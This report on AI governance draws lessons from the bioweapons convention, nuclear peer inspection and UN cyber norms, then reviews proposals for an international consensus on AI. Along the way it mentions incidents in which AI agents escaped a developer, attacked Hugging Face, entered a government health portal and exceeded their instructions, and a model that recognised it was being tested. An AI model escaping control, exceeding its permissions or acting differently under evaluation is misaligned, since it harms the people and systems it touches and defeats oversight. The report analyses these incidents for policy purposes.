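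The lack of inspectors also made it hard to clear a country of a false charge. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, the United States accused the Soviet Union in 1981 of supplying fungal poisons known as mycotoxins for use in South-East Asia. Many scientists later concluded that the "yellow rain" cited as evidence was mostly bee droppings, but the convention had no procedure that could settle the matter. Nor could the United States prove that it had ended its own programme in 1969. Former Soviet scientists have said they assumed the programme was continuing in secret, and in an assurance game that assumption is enough to make a country join an arms race.

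In the 1990s, diplomats tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, encouraged by the Chemical Weapons Convention, which already had them (Cross, 2021). Their mandate called for measures that were reliable but also "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025), and those aims conflict. The draft protocol provided for visits to randomly selected sites and rapid investigations of suspected weapons work (Klotz, 2019).

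In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. He said the approach used for other weapons was "not a workable structure for biological weapons", and that inspections would put military and commercial secrets at risk. NTI reports that other governments thought the draft balanced intrusion and secrecy reasonably well, but that the chairman saw little point in continuing without a country that had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries. That autumn somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. At a conference a few weeks later, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate.

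Mahley had a point about the technology. Any country with a modern drug industry could make these weapons, and a vial of bacteria can grow into a stockpile, so inspectors could not keep accounts of it as they do with plutonium. Weak inspections also provide little reassurance. If a government thinks a rival is 40 per cent likely to be honest, a clean report from inspectors who catch only 20 per cent of cheats raises that probability to just

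0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.45

Still, the American decision left members with no routine inspections at all, and they have not agreed on any since.

Despite the Soviet violation, the norm against biological weapons appears to have restrained most states. Nearly 190 countries have joined the convention, and none openly claims a right to have the weapons. According to NTI, many have withdrawn their reservations to the Geneva Protocol, which would have let them retaliate with biological weapons. States that broke the ban hid their programmes, which is costly and limits how much an army can train with a weapon. The US government said in 2024 that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes. If that is right, they are a small share of the countries that could build one.

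It is hard to say how much of this restraint comes from the norm. Biological weapons are unreliable on a battlefield and less necessary for a country that has nuclear ones. Canada, France and Britain closed their programmes in the 1950s, long before the convention. But the convention probably helped make those closures permanent, since a government that wanted to restart its programme would have to break a treaty and deceive its own scientists and allies.

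### Peer inspection after Three Mile Island

Five days before the leak at Sverdlovsk, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, and operators there had made a similar mistake. That reactor escaped serious damage because it was running at low power. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wanted it to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

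President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. Its recommendations, as classified in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, went well beyond equipment and covered management involvement, shared standards, professionalism and learning from experience. By December 1979 the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to pursue these aims, and every American nuclear operator joined.

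INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff on loan from other operators, spends about two weeks watching people work, interviewing them and checking how they handle problems. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had long been reluctant to judge management, because it thought too much interference would weaken the owners' sense of responsibility. INPO could judge management more easily because it belonged to the owners.

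INPO cannot fine anyone, so it relies partly on embarrassment. In a closed session at a yearly conference, it shows the industry's chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive whose plant is near the bottom sits among colleagues who know that an accident there could ruin them too. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets operators' premiums.

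In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees calls INPO's record a surprising success for self-regulation. His title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident anywhere could lead the public to reject nuclear power everywhere. The federal Price-Anderson Act also makes the operators financially dependent on one another. If damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor.

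Peer pressure sometimes failed until the regulator acted. For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left. The plant did not restart until 1989. Other operators could see what might happen to a company that ignored INPO.

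Law later incorporated some of INPO's standards. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to set requirements for training plant staff. The NRC instead issued a policy statement endorsing INPO's training scheme, but a federal court ruled in 1990 that a nonbinding statement did not satisfy the law. The NRC then wrote a binding rule that operators could meet through INPO accreditation. The two bodies also jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the American submission under the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

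### How much did INPO improve safety?

The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980, and less than one a year by the late 1990s. American reactors produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990, 88 per cent in 2000 and about 92 per cent in recent years.

INPO cannot take all the credit for the improvement. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) associated the deregulation of electricity markets, and the mergers that followed, with a 10 per cent increase in reactors' output, but these changes came too late to explain the improvement of the 1980s. Because every operator joined INPO, researchers cannot compare its members with American plants outside it.

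The record on meltdowns is only weak evidence that American commercial reactors became safer after Three Mile Island. They had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before that accident in 1979, and have run for more than 4,500 since without another meltdown. If the risk per reactor-year had stayed the same throughout, a single meltdown would still have had a 10 per cent chance of falling in the first 500 of those 5,000 reactor-years. The fall in emergency shutdowns is better evidence because there were hundreds of them.

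Both INPO and the NRC have missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had grown for years despite visits from both bodies. According to POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999), the NRC had considered safety issues resolved when plants had not made the improvements. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) credits the NRC with restoring a healthy safety culture at several plants, but finds signs of the same problems inside the agency, where staff were afraid to raise concerns.

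INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages operators to be frank but prevents the public from judging them. In 1992, a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. People who distrust AI companies would find a similar arrangement hard to accept.

### Eleven norms for cyberspace

Russia put information security on the UN's agenda in 1998, and from 2004 the UN convened six groups of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. The 2013 group agreed that international law applies to what states do online. The next group had experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and proposed 11 voluntary norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015).

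Under these norms, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful attacks. They should help a country whose infrastructure is under attack and encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. The experts limited the norm on infrastructure to a state's activity "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government that considers its attack lawful can also claim to have respected the norm. The experts provided no inspectors and no procedure for settling disputes over compliance.

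Five months after the UN published the norms, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers in Ukraine. Western governments blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The National's *When does a cyber attack count as an act of war?* (2026) classes the incident as an armed attack, the most serious legal category, which would justify self-defence.

The next group of experts, now from 25 countries, failed to agree in June 2017. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) identifies three disputed points: whether a victim may take countermeasures, whether it may defend itself by force, and whether the law of armed conflict applies online. Cuba argued that mentioning these rules would legitimise war in cyberspace. Markoff, the American delegate, disagreed in *Explanation of Position* (2017) and accused the objectors of believing that their states were free to act "with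 no limits or constraints on their actions". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review* (2017) records two explanations of the failure. One is that the experts had settled about 95 per cent of the text before Cuba refused at the last moment, and the other is that their differences were irreconcilable.

Markoff noted that the experts had made progress on the voluntary norms before the talks collapsed. They found it easier to agree on these than on how binding law applied. The UN then ran two sets of talks in parallel, one sponsored by the United States and one by Russia. Both reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021, this time with the support of every UN member.

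The UN now has a permanent forum on state conduct in cyberspace, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. Its working groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) warns that any state can still block a decision, and that a permanent body lacks the deadlines that used to force compromises. One state's objection is also enough to exclude an outside organisation. *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that 50 of 92 applicants were excluded, and that Russia objected to 43 of those 50.

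Russia nevertheless wants a binding treaty, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), while most Western governments prefer existing law and the voluntary norms. A government's preference for binding law therefore doesn't reliably show that it wants to be restrained. If a new treaty had no verification, Russia could cite it against other states with little effect on its own operations.

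### Have states followed the cyber norms?

Attacks have continued. Iran International's *UK says three-quarters of cyberattacks linked to hostile states including Iran* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dealt with 200 incidents involving critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, and that the centre's head linked three-quarters of attacks on such infrastructure to hostile states. The figures do not show how many incidents broke a norm, because spying on a power company may be lawful and damages nothing. It is also impossible to know how many attacks governments decided against.

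CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver* is harsher and argues that the norm against letting others misuse a state's territory has never been applied. It cites fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos that operate openly under local protection. "Never" may be too strong, since Russia arrested members of the REvil ransomware gang in January 2022 after an American request. But the cooperation broke down when Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, so it depended more on relations between the two governments than on the norm.

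The norms do give victims an agreed standard to cite. In July 2026 NATO accused Russia of disregarding them, as Bir (2026) reports in *NATO condemns Russia’s 'malicious' cyber activities*. Accusers can then coordinate sanctions without first arguing about how a responsible state behaves. The UN talks also produced a directory, opened in May 2024, of officials whom governments can contact in a crisis. The Indian Express credits such norms with building habits of consultation and a common language. These results are useful, but after two decades of talks they fall well short of controlling what states do in cyberspace.

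### What the three cases have in common with AI

| | Biological weapons | American nuclear power | State conduct in cyberspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding law** | A complete ban | Licences, safety rules and shared liability | General international law, with disputes over how it applies |
| **Shared norm** | No state openly defends having the weapons | Operators expect one another to meet high standards | Eleven voluntary norms |
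| **Who checked** | Nobody routinely | INPO and the NRC | Victims, governments and security companies |
| **What happened** | Most states complied, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale | Reliability improved greatly, with some serious lapses | Attacks continued, though governments use the norms to assign blame |

Legal force alone does not explain these outcomes. The ban on biological weapons was the strictest of the rules, yet it had the worst violation. Private nuclear operators with a voluntary institute improved more than governments with voluntary norms in cyberspace. Unlike governments in the other two cases, the nuclear operators had inspectors inside their plants, a financial interest in one another's safety, and a regulator that could close a plant that ignored its peers. No American statute clearly gives a regulator the same power over a frontier developer.

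Peer inspection should be easier to organise among frontier AI developers than it was among nuclear utilities, because there are only a few developers and INPO had to bring together several dozen utilities. But most utilities in 1979 had a local monopoly and could share their methods without losing customers, whereas AI developers compete directly and one may gain from another's accident.

Suppose a developer can spend an amount c to help a rival, which lowers the chance of a disaster at the rival by d. The disaster would cost the helper H in new restrictions and lost public trust, but would also bring it S in new business from the rival's customers. Helping pays only if

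d × (H − S) > c

If H is $2 billion and S is zero, as it is for a utility with its own territory, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth $20 million. If S is $1.5 billion, the same help is worth only $5 million. A developer that would have to spend $10 million to help should do so in the first case but not the second. A liability law like the Price-Anderson Act would raise H and so give competitors a reason to inspect one another.

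AI also changes faster than any of the older technologies except perhaps hacking tools. An INPO team that returns to a plant after two years usually finds the same reactor, while a team returning to a frontier developer after that long would find several new generations of models. It would therefore learn more by studying how staff handle warnings than by examining any one model.

Commercial incentives also support safety less in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor that has shut down earns nothing, so careful operation and profit mostly go together. AI agents are more valuable to customers when they persist at difficult tasks, but OpenAI's shelved GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that this persistence can make them more likely to exceed their instructions.

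The cyber norms would help little with runaway agents because they apply to states. Under the norms, a state should not "knowingly" let others misuse its territory, but the American government had no known warning that an OpenAI agent was entering Australia's Medicare portal. EU Cyber Direct adds that norms written for conduct that humans direct are hard to apply to autonomous systems. Still, diplomats are looking for ideas in the cyber talks. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines what those talks could offer discussions of military AI.

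### Could the July 2026 incidents unite AI developers?

Chesterman thinks major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The cases suggest a crisis is not enough. The anthrax letters of 2001 did not save the inspection protocol, and the leak at Sverdlovsk could not change behaviour abroad while the Soviet government concealed its cause. Three Mile Island had a large effect partly because the whole country watched it happen.

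The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was at least public, and the employees' letter, the pauses and the White House Accord all followed it. Because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, other developers could not easily dismiss the attack as one company's incompetence.

But the July attack by OpenAI's agents did far less harm to OpenAI than the Three Mile Island accident did to the plant's owner. The accident destroyed a reactor, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. OpenAI lost no comparable asset and went on selling its models. Kemeny's commission, which investigated the accident, could compel witnesses to testify and published its findings within seven months. The reviewers of the July attack worked at OpenAI's invitation and agreed not to judge its safeguards. Developers also disagree about whether slowing development is the remedy.

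The utilities set up INPO about nine months after their accident. AI developers would match that pace if they set up a joint inspection body by April 2027. The regular meetings planned under the Accord could be a start, but no one yet ranks the companies in front of their peers.

The closer parallel may be the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977. The incident revealed the same fault and human error that later wrecked Three Mile Island, but it did so little damage that the people who understood it could not get a warning to other plants. The AI developers' near miss has had more publicity, which gives them a better chance to learn from it. Learning from it depends on engineers at one company being able to find out in detail what went wrong at another, which antitrust law, trade secrets and fear of lawsuits all discourage.

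## What a broader consensus would have to contain

Governments, developers and the public disagree about how dangerous frontier AI is and what they want from it. They may still be able to agree on rules, because people often accept the same rule for different reasons. Philosophers and lawyers have studied when such agreements are possible and how they fail. Several groups of scientists and campaigners have drafted texts on what an agreement about AI should cover.

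### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls asked how a free society could stay stable when its citizens hold incompatible religions and philosophies. His answer, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), was an "overlapping consensus", in which citizens accept the same principles of justice for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. A Catholic may support religious freedom out of a belief that God wants people to come to faith freely, and an atheist out of a belief that the state should not judge beliefs. Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it gains nothing by breaking it, and that therefore ends if the balance of power shifts.

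An understanding between the American and Chinese governments would probably start as a truce of this kind, since each wants an advantage over the other. It would therefore depend more on inspections than an agreement among people who believed in the rule would.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, described a less demanding kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges often agree on who should win a case, and on a narrow rule for similar cases, without sharing a general theory of law. One may care about economic efficiency and another about fairness. They leave the deeper question alone because it would take too long to settle, if they could settle it at all. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) rested on a similar kind of agreement. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of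 rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to a dispute between researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about far more powerful future systems. They argued that the two groups could set the dispute aside where they could not expect to settle it soon and both wanted urgent action. One example is a norm that researchers should consider possible misuse before publishing. Some would support it because criminals could use new methods to exploit people, and others because open publication might eventually spread systems that nobody can control.

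Suppose, however, that someone invents a method that makes AI much better at improving itself but no better at fraud. Researchers who worry about crime have no reason to hold it back, and may even want it published so that a few companies cannot keep it to themselves. Those who worry about loss of control have a very strong reason to keep it secret. Both groups have considered misuse, as the norm requires, but they disagree about whether to publish. Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons do not know where their agreement stops.

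If two judges who agreed last year disagree this year, their court can still decide the case because the panel votes and the result binds the parties. Governments have no such court for AI, so they would need to agree on a procedure for hard cases before the first one arose.

Stix and Maas also warn against vague wording. Almost anyone can accept that developers should be responsible, but a promise to run certain tests before selling a product commits whoever makes it to a specific action. By that standard, the "joint guardrails" that President Trump announced in Shenzhen were not yet an agreement.

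### Four texts and the people behind them

The Singapore Consensus deals with research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) drew on a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, who took part as individuals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) updated it with contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and several governments' AI safety institutes. The contributors did not sign it as a commitment. It is presented as "not a policy document", which made it easier for competitors to take part.

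Western and Chinese scientists have also met five times since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), most recently in London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The signatories of their statements include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. At Oxford in 2023 they asked governments to "rein in reckless competition", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing the next year they proposed red lines, which are uses or behaviours of AI that governments would prohibit. Six months later in Venice, they proposed ways to enforce these red lines.

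More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits launched in September 2025. They include 11 former heads of state and ministers, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer that had signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed at the launch, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Jackson (2025) notes in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late* that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had signed an earlier statement that called AI risk a global priority but did not ask for binding rules.

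The Chinese text is the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the work. Most contributors came from Chinese companies, universities and public bodies, with a few from Europe, Russia, Brazil and elsewhere. The text shares Beijing's emphasis on development and the United Nations, but it is not government policy.

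| | Singapore Consensus, 2026 | International Dialogues, 2023–2026 | Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | World Internet Conference, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared facts** | Joint research priorities | Joint research on verification | A brief from the UN's scientific panel | Joint tracking of the technology |
| **Definitions** | A glossary for this text only | Short descriptions of each red line | Left to experts and diplomats | A common classification of risks |
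| **Red lines** | Research on how to define them | Self-replication, power-seeking, deception, help with weapons or cyberattacks | A binding list, with examples only | Agreement on preventing loss of control |
| **Capability thresholds** | Agreed risk thresholds | Early-warning levels below the red lines | Thresholds shared by all advanced developers | Stronger duties for frontier models |
| **Independent evaluation** | Secure access for outside testers | Independent audits | Compulsory audits under national law | Audits and shared testing tools |
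| **Incident reporting** | Shared reports | Reports and emergency plans | No proposal | Urgent notice across borders |
| **Verification** | Hardware that can prove compliance | Research on methods | An impartial international body | Reviews of compliance |
| **Consequences** | No sanctions | Loss of market access | Severe penalties under national law | Damage to a country's reputation |
| **Benefits** | Shared safety research | Safety as a global public good | No proposal | Technology transfer and development funds |
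| **Revision** | Updated after about a year | Regular updates | No proposal | Periodic reviews |

The agreement between these texts is less impressive than it looks, because many of the same people worked on them. Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues, signed the red-lines call and sat on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Zeng Yi also signed the call, and he and Ó hÉigeartaigh both contributed to the first Singapore text. These scientists have shown that Americans, Europeans and Chinese can agree on a good deal. But the consent of people who think the dangers are exaggerated would matter too, and they had little reason to take part.

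### Facts and definitions

Facts should be the easiest part of an agreement, because governments can share them without sharing values. Stephen Clare, lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, told China Daily that when governments commissioned it, they had many questions about AI and little consensus on the technical realities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser, while independent experts controlled the content. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that the United States commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version.

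The leaders of the UN's scientific panel tried to avoid such refusals by making no policy recommendations. They thought advice would politicise their evidence, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The United States had voted against the panel's membership anyway. No law can make a government believe a scientific report, so agreement on the facts depends mainly on a norm that governments consult the same assessment even when it is inconvenient. But a law could require developers to provide the data that assessors need and only developers have.

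Hardly anyone opposes common definitions in principle, but governments can benefit from keeping terms vague. Chesterman describes a UN expert group on autonomous weapons that has met every year since 2017 and has been held up by disputes over the meaning of "lethal autonomous weapon system" and "meaningful human control". The Singapore Consensus avoided such disputes by including a glossary that applies only to its own text. This made it possible to finish the document, but an inspector could not use the glossary to enforce a rule.

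A post on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, suggests that experts define terms by describing one case that is clearly acceptable and one that is clearly not, then using further cases to narrow the grey area between them. A tester can observe whether a system has copied itself without permission, but "power-seeking" is harder to define because a system may ask for more computing time to finish a legitimate task. Researchers and standards bodies are best placed to draft the definitions, but regulators in different countries can apply the same rule only if a law or treaty adopts one version.

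### Red lines and capability thresholds

Some red lines restrict what people do with AI, such as giving it control of nuclear weapons or using it to make sexual images of children. Ordinary law can handle these, since a prosecutor only has to prove that somebody did it. Other red lines restrict what a system itself may do, whatever its user wants. The OECD post argues that developers should have to prove in advance that a system will not cross such a line. It says of the developers of today's language models that "probably they cannot", because nobody understands the models well enough and users keep finding ways round the safeguards. It concludes that developers should have to design safer systems. Companies will understandably resist a rule that their current products could not meet.

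The Trump administration objects to most international regulation. Transformer reports that its AI Action Plan complained of "burdensome regulations" and of efforts that Chinese companies had influenced. Xi Jinping sounds more favourable. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), he called in July 2026 for "a consensus-based global governance framework" and measures to prevent loss of control. He did not name any behaviour that China would ban. MIRI campaigns for an international halt and chose statements that it found encouraging.

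Even an agreed red line could leave out the cases people worry about most. One of the campaign's examples would forbid systems that significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". A company whose managers approved each step could automate nearly all its research without breaking that rule. Another would forbid the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI rather than being released, and they disrupted no infrastructure, so that rule might not cover them. The campaign endorses no particular wording and leaves the drafting to scientists and diplomats. Red lines need both law and a norm among managers about what they should refuse to authorise.

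A capability threshold is more flexible than a ban because crossing it adds duties, such as tests or stronger security. The Venice scientists wanted early-warning thresholds so that developers would have to act before a model reached a red line. A column in The Indian Express recommends internationally agreed thresholds that would trigger testing before release. The main political objection comes from those who want to keep or gain a lead.

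There is also a scientific objection. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes how Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Claude 4.6. The model's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that Apollo did not consider the results reliable evidence of how it would behave outside one. Training computation, which the European and American laws use, is easier to measure but is a poor guide to particular dangers, as is perplexity, on which OpenAI's chief scientist wants to base voluntary limits. A law could therefore require testing now, but testers need professional norms for a good test before a law can attach serious consequences to the result.

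### Evaluation, incident reports and verification

Independent evaluation has the widest support of any element. The White House Accord includes outside auditors, about 30 governments have asked for independent testing, and a Chinese state research institute launched an initiative in July to pool testing methods and resources. The disagreement is over whether testing should be compulsory and how much access testers should get. An American executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, but rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing, and that the standards agency with the relevant expertise has only a consultative role.

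Developers worry that outside evaluators will expose trade secrets, and governments will not want foreigners examining models their armies use. Secure facilities could let evaluators run tests without copying the model. A law has to guarantee access, because a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation when it expects a bad result. Whether evaluators try hard to find faults depends more on the norms of their profession than on law, and the Singapore Consensus describes those norms as still immature.

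The Singapore Consensus argues that AI developers have a mutual interest in reporting incidents. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but share safety information, because a crash makes people more afraid of flying in anyone's aircraft. AI developers could do the same with little loss of competitive advantage. This is plausible for failures that frighten everyone, but less so for smaller ones, since a developer's rivals may gain customers from them. Fear of lawsuits and of revealing unrepaired flaws also discourages developers from reporting openly.

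The World Internet Conference text cites two nuclear precedents that deserve more attention. One is a treaty that requires governments to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could affect other countries. It was adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, which shows that diplomats can work quickly when they are frightened enough. The other is a scale that ranks nuclear events from 1 to 7. On a similar scale for AI, a break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would rank low, whereas California's definition probably excludes it. The law would require reporting and protect those who report honestly. But companies would share near misses fully only if engineers, like good pilots, considered it a disgrace to hide one.

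All four texts support verification in some form, but the two governments that matter most do not yet accept it. The United States rejects centralised international control, and China has not offered to open its laboratories. The World Internet Conference text mentions nuclear inspections as a precedent, though its detailed proposals lean towards regular reviews of how countries carry out their commitments. Governments would need a treaty to admit inspectors and settle what they may see. A norm of openness would help, but neither government would trust the other to follow it voluntarily when its own security is at stake.

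### Consequences, benefits and revision

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows how consequences, benefits and revision can support one another. Members stopped trading the chemicals with countries outside the treaty. From 1990, a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes. Members can tighten the phase-out schedule by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, without negotiating a new treaty. Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

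The Venice statement proposes a similar penalty, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which would make access to markets depend on compliance with global standards. China would probably object if Western governments wrote those standards. The World Internet Conference text criticises rules made by "small cliques" and proposes instead to assess each country's compliance publicly and let its reputation suffer. Two decades of cyber talks make it hard to believe that embarrassment alone would deter a powerful state. Washington also resists penalties, threatening retaliation when Europe fines an American company. Consequences need law more than any other element of a consensus does, although norms help to expose breaches.

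Many governments care more about their share of AI's benefits than about safety. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its dialogue in July. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. An agreement about safety alone could therefore please researchers but offer most governments little that they want. The Indian Express column advises India to accept oversight only in return for fair access to computing power and models.

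The World Internet Conference text proposes development funds, technology transfer and lighter duties for poorer countries. Negotiators would have to decide whether to count China among them, since it calls itself a developing country but has the second-largest share of AI computing power. The United States is restricting exports of advanced chips and will not want a treaty that undoes this. Safety researchers worry that sharing powerful models also spreads the danger. Supervised access to models over the internet, and training for regulators, would meet part of the demand without handing over weights that nobody can recall. Both cost money, so they would need a treaty or at least a budget.

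Almost everyone accepts that AI rules must change with the technology. The Singapore Consensus revised its priorities after about a year and added a separate section on society's ability to withstand AI failures, because preventive measures were not working well enough. The objections are about who decides on the changes. Governments dislike being outvoted, and companies want to know next year's rules before they invest. A voting procedure like the Montreal Protocol's needs binding law. It also needs members who are used to following a scientific assessment, or each vote will reopen the original dispute. The same procedure could settle hard cases in which people who agreed for different reasons turn out to disagree.

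### What the red-lines call achieved by its deadline

The Global Call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". By early December there was no such agreement, and no negotiation under way that could produce one by the end of the year.

The campaign had suggested several steps towards it. Governments could have endorsed the first red lines at the New Delhi summit in February, but the declaration there was voluntary and required little of frontier developers. The UN's scientific panel could have written a brief on red lines, but according to Tanner and colleagues, its planned briefs are on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The campaign had hoped the UN dialogue in July would define red lines, but some participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought it had stayed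 abstract. The campaign also wanted a joint ministerial statement by December. The closest thing to one was the September call by Norway, Finland and their partners, which raised the possibility of a new institution but named no red line and opened no treaty negotiations.

The campaign can claim smaller successes. It held six workshops in five countries, and says participants in each independently identified the same six areas of unacceptable risk, from help with weapons of mass destruction to harm to children. This is some evidence of agreement on the areas of concern, though the organisers chose whom to invite. The organisers are too generous in counting Vice President Vance among leaders who favour binding international guardrails, since he attacked excessive regulation when he was in Paris. In March the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons published a report that began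 to list ways people could misuse AI in its field, which could lead to more precise rules.

One of the campaign's examples did become enforceable law in the EU, where a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December. No major company's plans depended on allowing such systems.

### A few capable states or everyone?

Sceptics doubt that a broader consensus is worth waiting for. If every member has a veto, the least willing one sets the terms. Suppose five governments would accept waiting periods of at most 90, 60, 30, 14 and 0 days between frontier models. A unanimous agreement would have no waiting period. The campaign itself recommends red lines as "the lowest common denominator".

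The governments whose agreement matters most may be the least willing to give it. Chesterman observes that in the talks on autonomous weapons, the more able governments were to deploy such weapons, the less willing they tended to be to accept even non-binding commitments. He sees no consensus on AI and even less willingness to act together, while AI is developing much faster than the climate is changing.

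A smaller agreement could be stricter. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. If an agreement covers a share s of this computing power and lowers the risk from it by a fraction r, then as a rough guide

overall reduction in risk = s × r

A universal agreement so weak that r is only 5 per cent would lower total risk by 5 per cent. A stricter deal between the United States and China, with r at 30 per cent, would lower it by 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 per cent. If all the other countries adopted excellent rules and halved their own risk, total risk would fall by 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. These values of r are invented, and risk is not strictly proportional to computing power. Other countries can also influence American and Chinese developers through their markets. Still, the calculation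 shows why the participation of the United States and China, even if they are reluctant, matters more than that of many willing countries.

But a deal between two powers would also have weaknesses. People in most countries distrust both governments to regulate AI, and states that had no say in the rules might host developers who wanted to avoid them. An agreement limited to Western countries would be worse. The Indian Express column points out that applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America already run on Chinese open models, and predicts that China would respond with its own bloc and standards. Two blocs are beginning to form. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI growth, and in July 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

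An agreement can start with many states and weak obligations, or with fewer states and stricter ones, and both approaches have precedents. Chesterman notes that human rights law began with shallow obligations, which is why many states joined, and grew stricter over decades. The Montreal Protocol began with 24 countries and the European Community, which accepted real limits, and now includes every member of the UN. Its trade rules gave outsiders a reason to join. The United States helped lead those negotiations, but it opposes a comparable regime for AI. Chemical companies could also see a market for substitutes, whereas no company has a safer product that would replace a frontier model.

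Different parts of the consensus need different countries to take part. A scientific assessment gains credibility from wide participation, and almost every country can ban an abusive use of AI on its own territory. A capability threshold with inspections would need the United States and China but could start without most other countries, provided they received enough of the benefits to join later. The governments behind the September call could begin sharing incident reports next year without the United States or China, but they would need both to set a limit on frontier models.
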